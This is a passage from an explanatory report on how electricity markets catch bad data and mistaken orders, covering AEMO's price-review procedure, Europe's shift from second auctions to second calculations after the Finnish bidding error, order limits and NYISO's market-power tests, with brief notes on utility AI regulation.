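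NERC has begun checking its security standards against new risks, and Buchanan (2026) lists AI among them in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, a July presentation. The roadmap's recommendations include possible changes to the standards, new security guidance and continued monitoring of risks, according to the American Public Power Association. The roadmap also warns that a growing share of the equipment that matters to grid operation, including some systems run by third parties, falls outside the standards' two stricter tiers. A gate that controls many small batteries could also fall outside those tiers, even if the batteries together are as large as a power station.

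In its guidance, Ofgem asks energy companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance creates no new duties, but licence conditions still apply, and using AI is no defence for breaching them.

NIST's 2023 framework divides AI risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. It defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, similar to pL in the cost model. Under the framework, organisations should define and document how people oversee an AI system, and regularly check that the system can fail safely. CISA recommends the framework but cautions that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial equipment.

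New York's order could give such voluntary documents more weight. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) describes the inquiry behind the AI inventories mentioned earlier, which were due by 16 November. The utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the state's Public Service Commission will compare with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", Utility Dive reports. NIST's framework is an obvious candidate. If the commission starts to treat it as the norm, a New York utility that ignores it may have to explain why, even though the framework is voluntary.

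Utilities must report their AI use twice a year and say what kind of AI each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The reports may not show how many learned detectors can halt a transaction, because a utility could list "anomaly detection" without saying what an alert does. The order also defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so some utilities may count fixed rules that others leave out. The commission could make the reports more useful by also asking whether each detector can halt a transaction, who can release it, and what happens if nobody does.

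## Reviewing flagged electricity prices in Australia

Australia's main electricity market has had a process for reviewing flagged prices since June 2006, and its public record is unusually detailed. A fixed rule, with no machine learning, flags prices that change abruptly. Staff at the market operator, AEMO, then have 30 minutes to decide whether bad data caused the change.

### Thirty minutes to reject a price

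Every five minutes, a dispatch program calculates how much each power station should produce and the price in each of the market's five regions. It uses grid measurements, demand forecasts and formulas for the grid's limits. When one of these inputs is plainly wrong, AEMO calls it a manifestly incorrect input. Before 2006, the market's rules provided no way to correct the resulting price, so it was used for settlement.

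AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) sets out how the gate works. When the rule flags a five-minute interval, the system automatically notifies the market that the price isn't firm yet. There are three possible outcomes:

- If staff find a manifestly incorrect input, they reject the interval's prices, and the prices from the last sound interval replace them.
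- If staff find no such input, they accept the original prices, which become firm.
- If nobody decides within 30 minutes, the original prices become firm automatically.

Later intervals also come under review until staff decide on the first one or its 30 minutes run out. Prices are held before review and released by default if staff don't decide in time. The hold applies only to the price. Power stations have already received their instructions, and rejecting a price doesn't change what they produced.

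Companies' own bids and offers don't count as inputs under the market's rules, so a trader who types the wrong price is bound by it. That seems sensible, because otherwise a company could claim a mistake whenever a bid lost money, and staff would have only half an hour to judge whether the claim was honest. Under the same rule, this procedure could not have corrected the Finnish price of −€500, which came from a mistaken offer.

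### The trigger formula and one flagged price

The rule compares each region's price, P, with the price five minutes earlier. It also compares the planned flow, F, on each line that connects the region to its neighbours. Let m be the smaller of the two prices, ignoring minus signs. The price test has two versions:

- if m is above X: |P now − P before| / m > Y
- if m is X or less: |P now − P before| > X × Y

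The flow test is |F now − F before| > Z.

In the 2023 procedure, X is A$20 per megawatt-hour and Y is 3, or 4 in Tasmania. Z depends on the line and the direction. The second version of the price test avoids dividing by a price close to zero, because that division would make a change from A$1 to A$5 look very large. The rule flags an interval only if it passes both the price test and the flow test, except that the price test is enough when the region has lost its connection to the rest of the grid.

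AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) lists every interval that the rule flagged in 2021. One entry is for Queensland at 16:45 on 24 January. The price had fallen from $15,000.01 to $150.21 in five minutes. The smaller price is above $20, so the first version of the test applies:

(15,000.01 − 150.21) / 150.21 = 98.9

This is far above 3. The planned flow out of Queensland on QNI, the main line to New South Wales, had risen from 241 to 1,023 megawatts (MW). That change was more than three times the 240 MW threshold, so the rule flagged the interval.

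Staff accepted the price, but AEMO later concluded that they should have rejected it because the dispatch program had lost some of its measurements. The mistake is understandable, since a drop from $15,000 to $150 looks like the end of a problem, and the rule raises the same alert whether an error is starting or ending.

The rule did not flag the interval in between, at 16:40, when the price jumped from $2,173 to $15,000. The price test gives 5.9, but the flow on QNI had changed by only about 23 MW. Something similar happened in Tasmania three days later, after somebody accidentally disabled a protection scheme on Basslink, the cable to Victoria. The rule flagged 14:15, when the price rose from about $34 to $1,279. At 14:20 the program calculated a price of almost $1.9 million, which included penalties for breaking grid limits. AEMO caps such prices before publishing them. The flow had changed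 by only 78 MW, so the rule did not flag that interval separately.

### A correction that worked

AEMO's *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021) describes an error that staff caught in time on 17 June 2021. At 11:00, AEMO allowed the grid company AusNet to replace metering equipment at Dederang, a substation in Victoria. At about 12:10, alarms flagged some of the substation's transformer readings as suspect. Staff replaced a few of these readings by hand, but other bad readings reached the dispatch program, which calculated that a transformer was close to overloading.

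| Interval ending | Victorian price as calculated | Corrected price | Time of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | $204.13 | $184.88 | 12:34 |
| 12:20 | $15,000.01 | $184.88 | 12:35 |
| 12:25 | $1,398,663.37 | $184.88 | 12:41 |
| 12:30 | $15,515.03 | $184.88 | 12:46 |

The rule flagged the first two intervals, and the other two came under review because they followed those two. Staff replaced the last bad readings at 12:29 and then began to reject prices. The time limit runs from the start of the interval, so staff had about six minutes left to reject the first interval's price.

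They also had good independent evidence, since the data alarms pointed to the same substation where they knew a crew was changing meters. AEMO does not say what staff had on their screens in January, so we can't tell whether those staff had worse evidence or used it less well.

The correction was crude because it applied the 12:10 prices to all regions, whether or not the bad readings had affected them. In Queensland, it changed the price for the last interval from $19.14 to −$72.03. A full recalculation would have been more accurate but taken longer.

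### Why the required precision proved unachievable

The market's original rules required at least half of the flagged intervals to involve a real error, including intervals when the program had just returned to correct inputs. According to AEMC's *Removal of Performance Standard for Identifying Manifestly Incorrect Inputs* (2009), a decision by the body that makes the market's rules, a review in August 2006 linked only 8.26% of the flagged events to a manifestly incorrect input. NEMMCO, the market operator at the time, changed the triggers, and in 2007 it tested higher and lower ones on historical data, but no setting reached 50%. AEMC dropped the requirement in February 2009 because NEMMCO could not meet it, though the operator still had to review and report on the procedure.

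Most false alarms came from ordinary events that move prices and flows as abruptly as errors do, such as a power station changing its offers or lightning forcing the operator to limit a line. These events are much more common than bad data, so the base-rate problem from the cost model also occurs in a real market.

Better data can lower a detector's precision. Suppose the rule flags 92 normal events and eight errors a year, for a precision of 8%. If the operator improves its measurements so that only two errors remain, the rule still flags the 92 normal events, and precision falls to about 2% even though the market is better off. A company that rewards its staff for high precision could discourage them from fixing the data.

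By 2020, precision had fallen to zero. AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021) reports 376 flagged intervals that year, none of which contained an error. Two causes account for 70% of them:

- In 150 cases, companies changed their offers and the flow shifted on Heywood, a line between Victoria and South Australia. They were mostly wind and solar farms moving between negative and positive prices.
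- In 113 cases, prices were negative in Queensland or New South Wales, which made the flow on a smaller line between them, Terranora, swing back and forth. When the price is negative, wasting energy in the line looks profitable to the dispatch program.

The false alarms also came in clusters. On the morning of 28 March 2021, the rule flagged 17 intervals in four and a half hours. Sixteen were flagged for swings of 80 to 83 MW on Terranora, just over the 80 MW threshold.

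### How well the staff did

The rule flagged 616 intervals in 2021. AEMO's review found errors in five of them, a precision of 0.8%. Staff wrongly accepted three of those five and correctly rejected the other two.

Staff were right about 613 of the 616 intervals, or 99.5%, but accepting every price without looking would have been right 99.2% of the time. They caught two of the five intervals with errors, or 40%, and with so few cases their true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Even that range is too narrow, because the five intervals belong to only three incidents, of which staff caught one and missed two.

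Before the error of 24 January 2021, the rule had raised at least 384 false alarms in a row, 376 in 2020 and eight in 2021. Staff may have stopped expecting to find anything. Laboratory experiments suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but three wrong decisions are too few to show that this happened at AEMO.

The gate can be worth its cost even at a precision of 0.8%, because a review costs far less than a wrong price. If a review costs $500, the reviews for 2021 cost about $308,000. If Victoria was using 5,000 MW on 17 June, buyers would have overpaid by about $6 million in each interval priced at $15,000, before accounting for any contracts that protect them from high prices. Sellers would have received that money, so it wouldn't have been a loss to society as a whole, but members would soon stop trusting a market in which bad readings move millions of dollars.

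False alarms are a problem for traders, who can't rely on a price while it is under review. AEMO also points out that every unnecessary review is another chance to reject a sound price by mistake.

### What higher thresholds would have missed

To reduce false alarms, AEMO raised the flow threshold for Terranora from 80 to 100 MW and the one for Heywood from 150 to 300 MW in July 2022. It considered the changes unlikely to increase the risk of undetected errors. The swings on Terranora were usually below 100 MW, and Heywood's threshold had stayed at 150 MW when its capacity grew from 550 to 850 MW in 2015.

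The five errors from 2021 are a useful test of that judgement. The table compares the old and new thresholds with the changes in flow that triggered the alerts.

| Interval in 2021 | Line | Change in flow | Old threshold | New threshold | Staff decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January, 16:35 | QNI | 454 MW | 240 MW | 240 MW | Wrongly accepted |
| 24 January, 16:45 | QNI | 783 MW | 240 MW | 240 MW | Wrongly accepted |
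| 27 January, 14:15 | Basslink | 216 MW | 190 MW | 190 MW | Wrongly accepted |
| 17 June, 12:15 | Terranora | 81 MW | 80 MW | 100 MW | Correctly rejected |
| 17 June, 12:20 | Heywood | 153 MW | 150 MW | 300 MW | Correctly rejected |

The new thresholds would still have flagged all three intervals that staff got wrong, but neither of the two they got right. No other line's flow changed enough to trigger an alert in the four June intervals, so AEMO could not have used this procedure to correct a Victorian price of $15,000.

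The change may still have been right. It removed many false alarms, and two intervals from one incident are little evidence about future errors. But the old thresholds caught the June error by margins of 1 and 3 MW, and AEMO could have learned this by replaying its own list before the change.

### Prices that the rule didn't cover

The rule originally covered only energy prices. AEMO also buys frequency control services, which are reserves that keep the grid's frequency stable when a power station or a large consumer suddenly disconnects. In April 2022, a wrong input in a formula for these services caused a large price error in Tasmania, and a much bigger error followed in August.

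AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) traces the scheduling error to a software update at 11:30 on 10 August. The update was meant only to speed up the dispatch program, but afterwards, when a formula contained several calculated terms, the program calculated only the first and used default values for the rest. In one formula for the required reserves, a term that is normally close to zero had a default of 1,100 MW. The formula multiplied this term by four, which added 4,400 MW to the requirement.

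The program bought almost five times the usual amount of some services and still could not meet the requirement. Prices for these services hit the market's cap of $15,500 in every region for 13 intervals. The fault also made the program cut wind and solar output by about 1,000 MW, and some companies reduced output further in response to the prices. AEMO estimated that the extra services and energy would have cost about $200 million if the prices had stood.

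The review gate was never triggered during the episode because its rule didn't cover these services. Staff couldn't start a review themselves because the market's rules let them add an interval only if the gate had already flagged the previous one. They took about 40 minutes to identify software as the probable cause, which is longer than the 30-minute limit. They might still have rejected the prices in time, because a requirement above 4,500 MW is obviously wrong even when the cause is unknown. Reviewers should therefore be able to open a review when they notice something the detector missed.

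A different procedure, used when the program can't satisfy all its limits at once, put six of the 13 intervals under review. AEMO recalculated those prices with the old software the same day. It corrected the other seven the next day, a decision it called exceptional because the market's rules didn't provide for it. Generators could apply for compensation for lost output, but the fund held only about $5 million, and buyers of electricity couldn't claim from it.

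AEMO then extended the rule in a final decision in July 2023 (*Consultation on the amendment of automated procedures*, 2023), and the new triggers took effect that December. They flag an interval if the requirement for any of ten frequency services exceeds 500 MW in any region.

### Thousands of notices in 2026

A sudden change triggers the older energy rule, so an unusual situation that lasts all day may trigger it only at the beginning and the end. The new triggers depend on the level of the requirement, so they raise an alert every five minutes while it stays high.

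This became a problem in March and April 2026, when outages on several lines in northern New South Wales meant AEMO needed large reserves for long periods. The reserves have to cover the largest single loss the grid must withstand. During the outages, that was the loss of a line between regions, and some of these lines regularly carried more than 800 MW. AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026) counts 6,650 automated notices between the start of the year and 7 April, or almost 70 a day. The number of flagged intervals was probably about half that, because the system sends one notice when a review starts and another when the price becomes firm.

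With companies complaining and more line outages coming up, AEMO held a one-week consultation and raised the threshold to 1,000 MW on 28 April. The new threshold would still have caught the August 2022 error, but a mistake that raised a requirement from 300 to 900 MW would no longer be flagged.

AEMO then reconsidered all the triggers and published its decision on 23 September. The consultation covered the price parameter X, the flow thresholds for two major lines, the frequency services and a new line between New South Wales and South Australia (AEMO, 2026). It also proposed temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions. These would suit an outage like the one in March, because AEMO could loosen the rule for only a few weeks.

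The 2020 and 2021 figures predate all of these changes, so they don't measure the gate's current precision. AEMO's *Effectiveness of MII Procedures* lists newer annual reviews, including the 2024 review, published in December 2025. The 2025 review followed in July 2026, with a supplement covering 2016 to 2025.

### Would a learned detector do better?

AEMO's record shows how rare errors are in a well-run market, and they would be just as rare for a learned detector. AEMO didn't use one, so the record can't show how well it would perform. A year has 105,120 five-minute intervals, and the rule flagged about 0.6% of the sound ones in 2021. A learned detector that caught the same five errors but flagged only 0.1% of sound intervals would raise about 105 false alarms, for a precision of 4.5%. This would be a big improvement, but staff would still find nothing wrong in 21 out of 22 reviews.

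Such an improvement seems possible because the rule ignores much useful information. AEMO's annual reviews attribute most false alarms to changed offers, negative prices, shifts in demand or limits on a line, and a program could check for these explanations as soon as an alert appears. It should show them to staff rather than clear the alert, since a company may change its offers in the same five minutes that a meter fails.

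The rule also compares the dispatch program's results only with its earlier results, not with independent evidence. Corbet's *Suspect SCADA drove data discrepancy on 9th December 2024* describes an error that such evidence could have exposed. Bad data from one generating unit distorted the calculated demand for almost an hour and a half. At one point the program planned a flow of 1,255 MW from New South Wales to Victoria, while the meters showed 1,595 MW going the other way. A simple fixed rule or learned detector could detect that 2,850 MW gap.

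Training the detector is the harder problem because the reviews for 2020 and 2021 contain 992 flagged intervals but only three incidents to learn from. Engineers could add artificial errors, such as frozen meters or missing readings, but the detector might then recognise only those. The August 2022 error came from new software and affected prices that the operator wasn't monitoring, so a detector trained on past energy prices would probably have missed it too.

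### Western Australia checks the data first

Western Australia has a separate electricity market, also run by AEMO, where the main check comes before dispatch. AEMO's *Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2023), a draft procedure, says that AEMO checks the inputs and, where it can, replaces unsuitable data with data from another source. If it can't find a substitute for information that the dispatch program needs, it doesn't run the program for that interval. AEMO planned no automatic check after dispatch because it could not think of one that would fit into 30 minutes and that it wouldn't already have run.

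Checking first can prevent both wrong instructions to power stations and wrong prices, whereas the eastern procedure can correct only the price. But if bad data passes the first check, there is no second automatic check to catch it.

AEMO (2024) reports that in September 2024 a computer fault froze the estimate of output from rooftop and other small solar systems at 1,906.3 MW for almost six days. AEMO found that the frozen figure had caused manifestly incorrect prices in 992 of the 1,675 intervals it examined. The figure was plausible for a sunny afternoon but impossible at midnight, so a fixed rule that compared it with the time of sunset would have caught the error on the first evening. The eastern rule might not have helped, because it detects sudden changes and a frozen input doesn't change.

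In another case of a frozen value, in April 2025, readings of the power a large battery at Kwinana was drawing stopped updating, which distorted the demand forecast and then the prices (AEMO, 2025). AEMO had no correct forecast to use instead. An alert for any reading that stays exactly the same for an hour might have caught both faults, but it would also go off whenever a battery sat idle. For the battery, it would be better to compare the reading with a second meter, or to check when the equipment last sent a new value.

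## Checking orders before an electricity market clears

AEMO's staff review a price after power stations have received their instructions. Europe's power exchanges can act earlier because they calculate the next day's prices before publishing them. Until 2025, many of them responded to an extreme price by reopening the market to everyone. Now they correct only the order that caused the problem, if somebody finds it in time. The automatic checks use fixed rules, not learned detectors.

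### Reopening the market for 15 minutes

The exchanges called the old procedure a second auction. According to *Second auctions* (2024), a guide from the Austrian power exchange EXAA, the procedure began in France, Germany and nearby countries in the 2000s, when trading was thin and a lack of orders could push the price to an extreme.

If the provisional French price for 18:00 to 19:00 was, for example, €2,600 per megawatt-hour (MWh), above the threshold of €2,400, the exchanges reopened their order books for 15 minutes. The whole market waited while participants reviewed their own orders. They could change orders only for that hour, and only in ways that would make the price less extreme. A factory could cut its purchase, or a generator could offer more. If nobody changed anything, the original orders stood. The algorithm then ran again with the same data on line capacity, and the new result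 was final, even if the price had risen to €2,700.

The upper threshold was €1,500 until December 2022. EXAA's *SDAC News Second Auction Procedure* (2022) explains that prices were high that winter, and the exchanges worried that ordinary trading would regularly trigger second auctions and tie up their staff. They therefore raised the threshold to €2,400 from 7 December. The lower threshold moved from −€150 to −€500, presumably for a similar reason, since a windy or sunny day can produce a strongly negative price without any mistake. The auction doesn't allow prices below −€500, so after that change a low price triggered the procedure only when it reached that limit.

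Second auctions took place six times in 2022 and 2023. Prices got worse in three cases and improved negligibly in the other three. Only a small minority of participants changed their orders, sometimes less than 1%. Six cases is a small sample, and EXAA published these figures while the exchanges were considering whether to abolish the procedure. Still, it is plausible that most companies had nothing useful to change at 15 minutes' notice.

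The procedure was even less suited to catching mistakes, because traders get volumes wrong and the trigger was based on prices. SEMOpx's *Second Auction Removal in Day-Ahead Market*, a notice from the Irish exchange, says that most bidding errors do not move the price enough to reach the threshold. Nord Pool gives an example in which a company offers 500 MW too much at €30 and the market clears at €40. The company has sold power it didn't mean to sell, and the price may be wrong for everyone, but €40 looks normal. Widening the thresholds reduced false alarms but made such misses more likely.

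### Ten responses to a consultation

Between 24 November 2023 and 15 January 2024, the exchanges asked for views on abolishing second auctions. The mistaken Finnish order, placed the day before the consultation opened, strongly influenced the answers.

Ten organisations responded, among them the power companies EDF and Statkraft, several trade associations, a group of grid operators and the Baltic regulators. The All NEMO Committee, through which Europe's power exchanges cooperate, counted five responses against removal, three in favour and two without a clear preference (*MESC meeting slides*, 2024). Three of the five opponents would accept removal if the exchanges had another way to deal with mistaken orders, which would bring the number willing to accept it to six of the ten.

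Respondents wanted to keep the procedure mainly because of mistaken orders. The exchanges replied that it was meant to attract more orders and warn people about extreme prices, not to deal with mistaken orders. Some respondents also asked the exchanges to quantify how much riskier the daily timetable would become if second auctions stayed. The grid operators asked whether removing the procedure would lead to more curtailment, which happens when the auction can't fill all orders even at a price limit.

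The exchanges' own argument was mainly about time. They had to keep more than 30 minutes free every day for a procedure they used about three times a year. The switch to quarter-hour products would make each run of the algorithm 13 minutes longer, or 26 minutes for two runs. According to the All NEMO Committee's *Alternatives to SDAC second auction* (2024), this would leave no margin for any other problem.

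If the exchanges run out of time, they have to decouple the market, which means setting prices separately for countries or regions instead of in one shared calculation. Nord Pool's *Day-ahead incident update partial decoupling of Core and Nordic/Baltic regions* (2024) describes a partial decoupling that June, after another exchange had trouble with order submissions. Members in the Nordic and Baltic countries got 20 minutes to amend their orders, and final prices came out at 17:45, five hours later than usual.

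Fifteen countries dropped the second auction on 29 January 2025, according to the All NEMO Committee's *Second Auction decommissioned in SDAC as of 29 January 2025* (2025). The three Baltic countries were due to follow when the quarter-hour products arrived. The Nordic countries and Poland had never been part of the arrangement.

### Correcting one order

An exchange identifies a particular wrong order, usually together with the company that sent it. It then rejects the provisional results, changes or removes that order, and asks for a second calculation. Everyone else's orders stay the same.

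All NEMO Committee's *Q&As document on SDAC second calculation* (2024) gives that year's timetable, in Central European Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Orders close |
| 12:10–12:27 | The algorithm runs for the first time |
| 12:30–12:35 | An exchange can reject the results |
| From 12:35 | The exchange and the company correct the order |
| 12:45 | The exchanges announce a delay instead of publishing results |
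| 13:50 | They warn of a possible full decoupling |
| 14:20 | Final deadline for publishing the new results |

The first run takes 17 minutes, and publication follows 18 minutes later. If the second run and its publication take as long, the run has to start by 13:45, which leaves the exchange and the company up to 70 minutes to agree on a correction. If each run took 13 minutes longer and the final deadline stayed the same, they would have 44 minutes. That is still enough time for a phone call and a check of the company's forecast, but not for a legal dispute.

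The table compares the two procedures.

| | Second auction | Second calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A price reaches a threshold | An exchange rejects the results because of a specific order |
| Reviewer | Every participant, for its own orders | The exchange, usually with the company concerned |
| What can change | Any order for the affected hour | The wrong order only |
| Delay | 15 minutes for new orders, plus another run | However long the correction takes, plus another run; new results usually between 13:00 and 14:00 |
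| Risk of missing the deadline | Higher: many exchanges reopen at once, and people in a hurry make new mistakes | Lower: only one order book changes |

The main advantage of the second calculation is that it can correct a mistake at any price level, but somebody has to notice the mistaken order first. Under the old procedure, the whole market could see from an extreme price that something was odd. The exchanges don't publish the results they reject, so a trader who would have recognised the mistake from the price doesn't see it. In Nord Pool's example, the company found its error only after publication, when a second calculation was no longer possible.

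Because the results are kept secret, a trader who phones the exchange at 12:20 doesn't yet know whether the order was profitable and has less reason to lie. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing the two sets of prices and judging whether the exchange was right to intervene.

Each exchange decides for itself what counts as a significant error, and none of them has to request a second calculation. The exchanges say a single European rule would not work because markets and companies differ too much. They also say they won't correct small errors after 12:00. Some exchanges' rules let them remove an order without the company's consent. The company remains solely responsible for its orders in any case.

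SEMOpx (2025) requires members to report a wrong day-ahead order by 11:43 Irish time, 43 minutes after orders close. Other exchanges would do well to set an equally clear deadline, so that a trader who finds an extra zero in an order knows whether there is still time to report it.

If nobody objects, the exchanges publish the results. If an exchange rejects them, it must correct the order or withdraw its objection before the deadline, or the whole European market decouples. According to the exchanges' 2024 account, this had not happened in the previous ten years. They came close to the deadline on 7 October 2025 for a different reason, when one exchange couldn't load the results into its own trading system. MCSC's *Update on SDAC and SIDC* (2025), from the committee that steers the market coupling, reports a one-hour delay and a warning of full decoupling a few minutes before the last confirmation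 arrived. There might not have been time for a second calculation that day.

### How the Finnish order got through

Such a procedure has to catch orders like the one Kinect Energy placed in Finland for 24 November 2023. The company had planned to buy electricity but instead offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW.

Kinect first blamed an internal system error. It later told the Finnish energy authority, according to MTV Uutiset, that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by 1,000. A stand-in was trading that day and didn't know about the error. Kinect had the exact origin of the error removed from the public version of its statement as a business secret. Pekka Salomaa of the Finnish energy industry association wondered whether somebody had confused kilowatts with megawatts, which would match the thousandfold error. A wind farm expected to produce about 6,000 kilowatts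 would appear to produce 6,000 megawatts, slightly more than the combined output all of Finland's wind farms had reached that winter.

The average Finnish price for the day fell to −€203.40, according to *Bidding error sees Finnish day-ahead power price tumble to -203.40 euros/MWh*. Bloomberg put the Nordic average at €35.28. Since the price was −€500 for ten hours, it must have averaged about €8 in the other 14. Even an error this large left the price above the floor for most of the day, so a price trigger could easily have missed a smaller one.

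There were four chances to stop the order or undo its effect.

| Stage | Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| At Kinect | Compare the forecast with the wind farm's capacity | The stand-in trader sent the order |
| At the exchange, before noon | Follow up the alert and phone Kinect | Nobody acted on the alert in time |
| After the first run, before publication | Reject the results | The exchanges published them |
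| After publication | Run the auction again | The exchanges refused |

The account of the alert comes second-hand from *Finland's Black Friday*, a podcast by the energy news company Montel. Montel's Norway editor, Gert Ove Mollestad, who had spoken to Nord Pool's chief executive, said that Nord Pool's system marked the order with a red alarm, but staff didn't notice it soon enough and didn't make the usual phone call. Nord Pool declined to take part in the podcast or to tell Montel when the order had arrived. The arrival time matters because staff could do little about an order that came in at 11:58, but missing one that had been on the screen since 10:00 would be a serious failure of review. A week after the incident, the Nordic regulators asked Nord Pool, in a letter from NVE-RME, for a full timeline and an explanation of who had decided what.

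Nord Pool's help page shows other ways its check can fail. The check covers curve orders, which state a volume for each price, and a member can switch it off in the settings. If a trader approves a flagged order, the yellow mark disappears and Nord Pool's staff see the order marked as approved. They may then decide not to phone, even though the trader may have approved it by reflex. An exchange could avoid this by ignoring the trader's approval when an order is, say, ten times the usual size.

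After the prices were published, the Finnish grid operator, Fingrid, asked for a new run. Maarit Uusitalo, a manager at Fingrid, told Montel that the Nordic countries had no second auction and that the European procedures had no process for such a case. The exchanges later said, however, that the second calculation had existed before the Finnish error and that they had since clarified when to use it, including after a wrong order. It may be that a second calculation was technically possible in November 2023 but no one was confident that the rules allowed it.

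A second auction might have worked unusually well in the Finnish case. The price had reached −€500, the threshold in most countries that had the procedure, and Kinect would have had 15 minutes and a very strong incentive to look for its mistake. The case is therefore a fair argument for the old procedure, but a poor guide to ordinary errors, which Mollestad said usually involve one or two hundred megawatt-hours for a few hours.

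Kinect reportedly lost about €50 million, and Riku Merikoski, an analyst at the energy company Axpo, guessed that the total for all companies was well above €100 million. Finns also used much more electricity than expected, and Merikoski mentioned reports of blown fuses at the weak ends of local networks. He argued on the podcast that even a five-hour delay in publishing prices would have been minor compared with this damage. The partial decoupling seven months later delayed prices by exactly five hours, which was disruptive but, as far as we know, didn't cost anyone tens of millions of euros.

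It is less clear how close Finland came to the shortage its government feared. Uusitalo said Fingrid hadn't been worried about having enough capacity, since the power stations were still there. Fingrid's bigger problem was that it couldn't use the auction results, as it normally does, to see which stations would run the next day.

### What changed after the Finnish error

In its note to the Council of the European Union, Finland asked for exchanges to be both able and required to correct obvious mistakes. The second calculation makes correction possible. When NVE-RME closed its inquiry into Nord Pool in October 2024, it asked the exchange to keep strengthening its safeguards. The regulators said they would bring the lessons to talks on revising the EU rules. A separate Finnish investigation under the EU's law on energy market manipulation was still open then. Kinect said it had introduced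 new measures to keep wrong orders from reaching the market.

The error also started an observation period under a rule that can automatically widen the price limits of Europe's day-ahead auction when prices get close to them. The Finnish price had passed the rule's lower trigger of −€350, and the period ran until 23 December, according to SEMOpx's *Harmonized Minimum and Maximum Clearing Price* (2023). One company's mistake therefore counted towards a possible lowering of the price floor across Europe.

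The exchanges have since proposed adding a liquidity condition so that prices in markets with little trading don't trigger the rule (ACER, 2025). The EU regulator approved an amended version of the method in 2026 (ACER, 2026). A liquidity condition may not help with a mistake like Kinect's, though, because an enormous order makes a market look busier. Excluding prices that result from a confirmed error would be simpler.

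### Limits that reject orders automatically

A hard limit on volume would probably have stopped the Finnish order without anyone having to notice an alarm. Finland described the offer as about 100 times larger than normal, so a limit of ten times the company's usual volume would have blocked it while allowing almost all correct orders.

The exchanges already use several automatic checks, though they don't publish the exact settings, citing competition law and differences between their markets. All NEMO Committee lists four kinds:

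- The order must be in the right format.
- The price must lie within the auction's minimum and maximum, which were −€500 and €4,000 in late 2023.
- The company must have enough collateral to pay for its purchases.
- The volume must lie within bounds that the exchange sets, for example from the company's past orders.

The price limits couldn't block Kinect's order because −€500 is a permitted price. A collateral check that covers only purchases would also have missed the problem, because Kinect owed money on a sale. The Nordic regulators noticed this and asked Nord Pool how such a sale affected the collateral it required. An exchange should base the check on the most a company might have to pay, whether it is buying or selling.

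SEMOpx lets members set their own thresholds for flagging orders. In its example, a trader enters €1,000 instead of €100. Both prices are well within the auction's limits, so the system flags the order only if the member has set a tighter threshold.

Size limits miss many ordinary mistakes. If a trader types 300 MW instead of 200 MW, the order stays below the limit if the company owns 400 MW of power stations. Nord Pool also describes a system fault in which only some of a company's orders reach the exchange, so the company sells too little. Size limits can't detect missing orders, so the company has to compare the total it sent with the total it planned. Nord Pool recommends that a second, independent person review the final orders.

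### Stopping a trading algorithm

A trading algorithm can send hundreds of wrong orders before a person reads the first alert. In 2024, the EU added Article 5a, on algorithmic trading, to its law against energy market manipulation. Companies that trade this way must have effective risk controls and suitable limits, and must prevent their systems from sending erroneous orders. Companies set the limits themselves. Nord Pool's guidance suggests limiting the volume, price and frequency of orders and monitoring them in real time.

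EU financial rules are more specific about emergency stops. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all of its unexecuted orders. This requirement covers trading in financial instruments such as electricity futures. It does not automatically cover a company that only buys and sells physical power, though such a company could sensibly install a kill functionality anyway.

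A kill switch can cancel only unmatched orders. If an algorithm has already bought 300 MWh by mistake, the company still owns that electricity after the algorithm stops. If the algorithm was halfway through a sound purchase, stopping it leaves the company short of electricity and exposed to the imbalance price. The company therefore needs someone ready to take over trading manually, and Nord Pool recommends regular training for this.

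Restarting trading can also take longer than stopping it. News of a large mistake may be inside information, because other traders would benefit from knowing that a company urgently needs to buy. Nord Pool advises companies to consider a trading stop while they assess whether it is. If so, the company has to publish the information before trading to correct its position.

Exchanges also set automatic limits because algorithms can send so many orders that the shared trading system slows down or fails. After a serious incident in the European intraday system on 6 September 2025, Nord Pool introduced extra measures that cut its load by around 2.5 to 3 million orders a day, according to the company's *Ensuring SIDC continuous trading stability through effective and fair corrective measures* (2026). These measures are not meant to protect the market from wrong orders.

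### New York replaces the offer

New York's grid operator, NYISO, goes further and changes offers itself to stop generators from using market power. Market power is the ability to raise the price by asking for more than a competitive market would pay. A program applies two fixed tests from NYISO's tariff.

The conduct test compares a generator's offer with its reference level, an estimate of what the generator would offer under competition. This estimate is often based on the generator's accepted offers from the previous 90 days. In most of the state, an offer fails if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. The impact test then determines whether the offers that fail raise the market price by more than 200% or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. Tighter limits apply in New York City when the lines into it are congested.

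Suppose a generator with a reference level of $40 offers at $400. The conduct limit is $140, which is the reference level plus $100, because $100 is less than 300% of $40. The offer is above that limit, so it fails the first test. The program then calculates the market price twice, once with the $400 offer and once with the $40 reference level in its place. If the two prices are $165 and $55, the difference of $110 exceeds the $100 impact limit, and the program replaces the $400 offer with $40. If the prices are $70 and $55, the difference is within the limit and the offer stands, even if the generator meant to enter $40 and typed $400 by mistake.

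No person reviews each case, so the quality of the decision depends heavily on the reference level. If gas becomes much more expensive overnight and the reference level hasn't caught up, the program may replace a sound offer with one that doesn't cover the generator's fuel. Generators can report higher fuel costs beforehand, so the human work happens when there's less hurry. These tests would not have caught the Finnish offer, because it was far too low rather than too high.

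The impact test would still be a useful addition to Europe's procedure. An exchange could estimate the price with and without each suspicious order, then first phone the company whose order moves the price most. Rerunning the full European algorithm for every suspicious order would take too long, but a rough calculation for one country would have been enough to rank Kinect's order first.

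## Stopping a pipeline on an alarm

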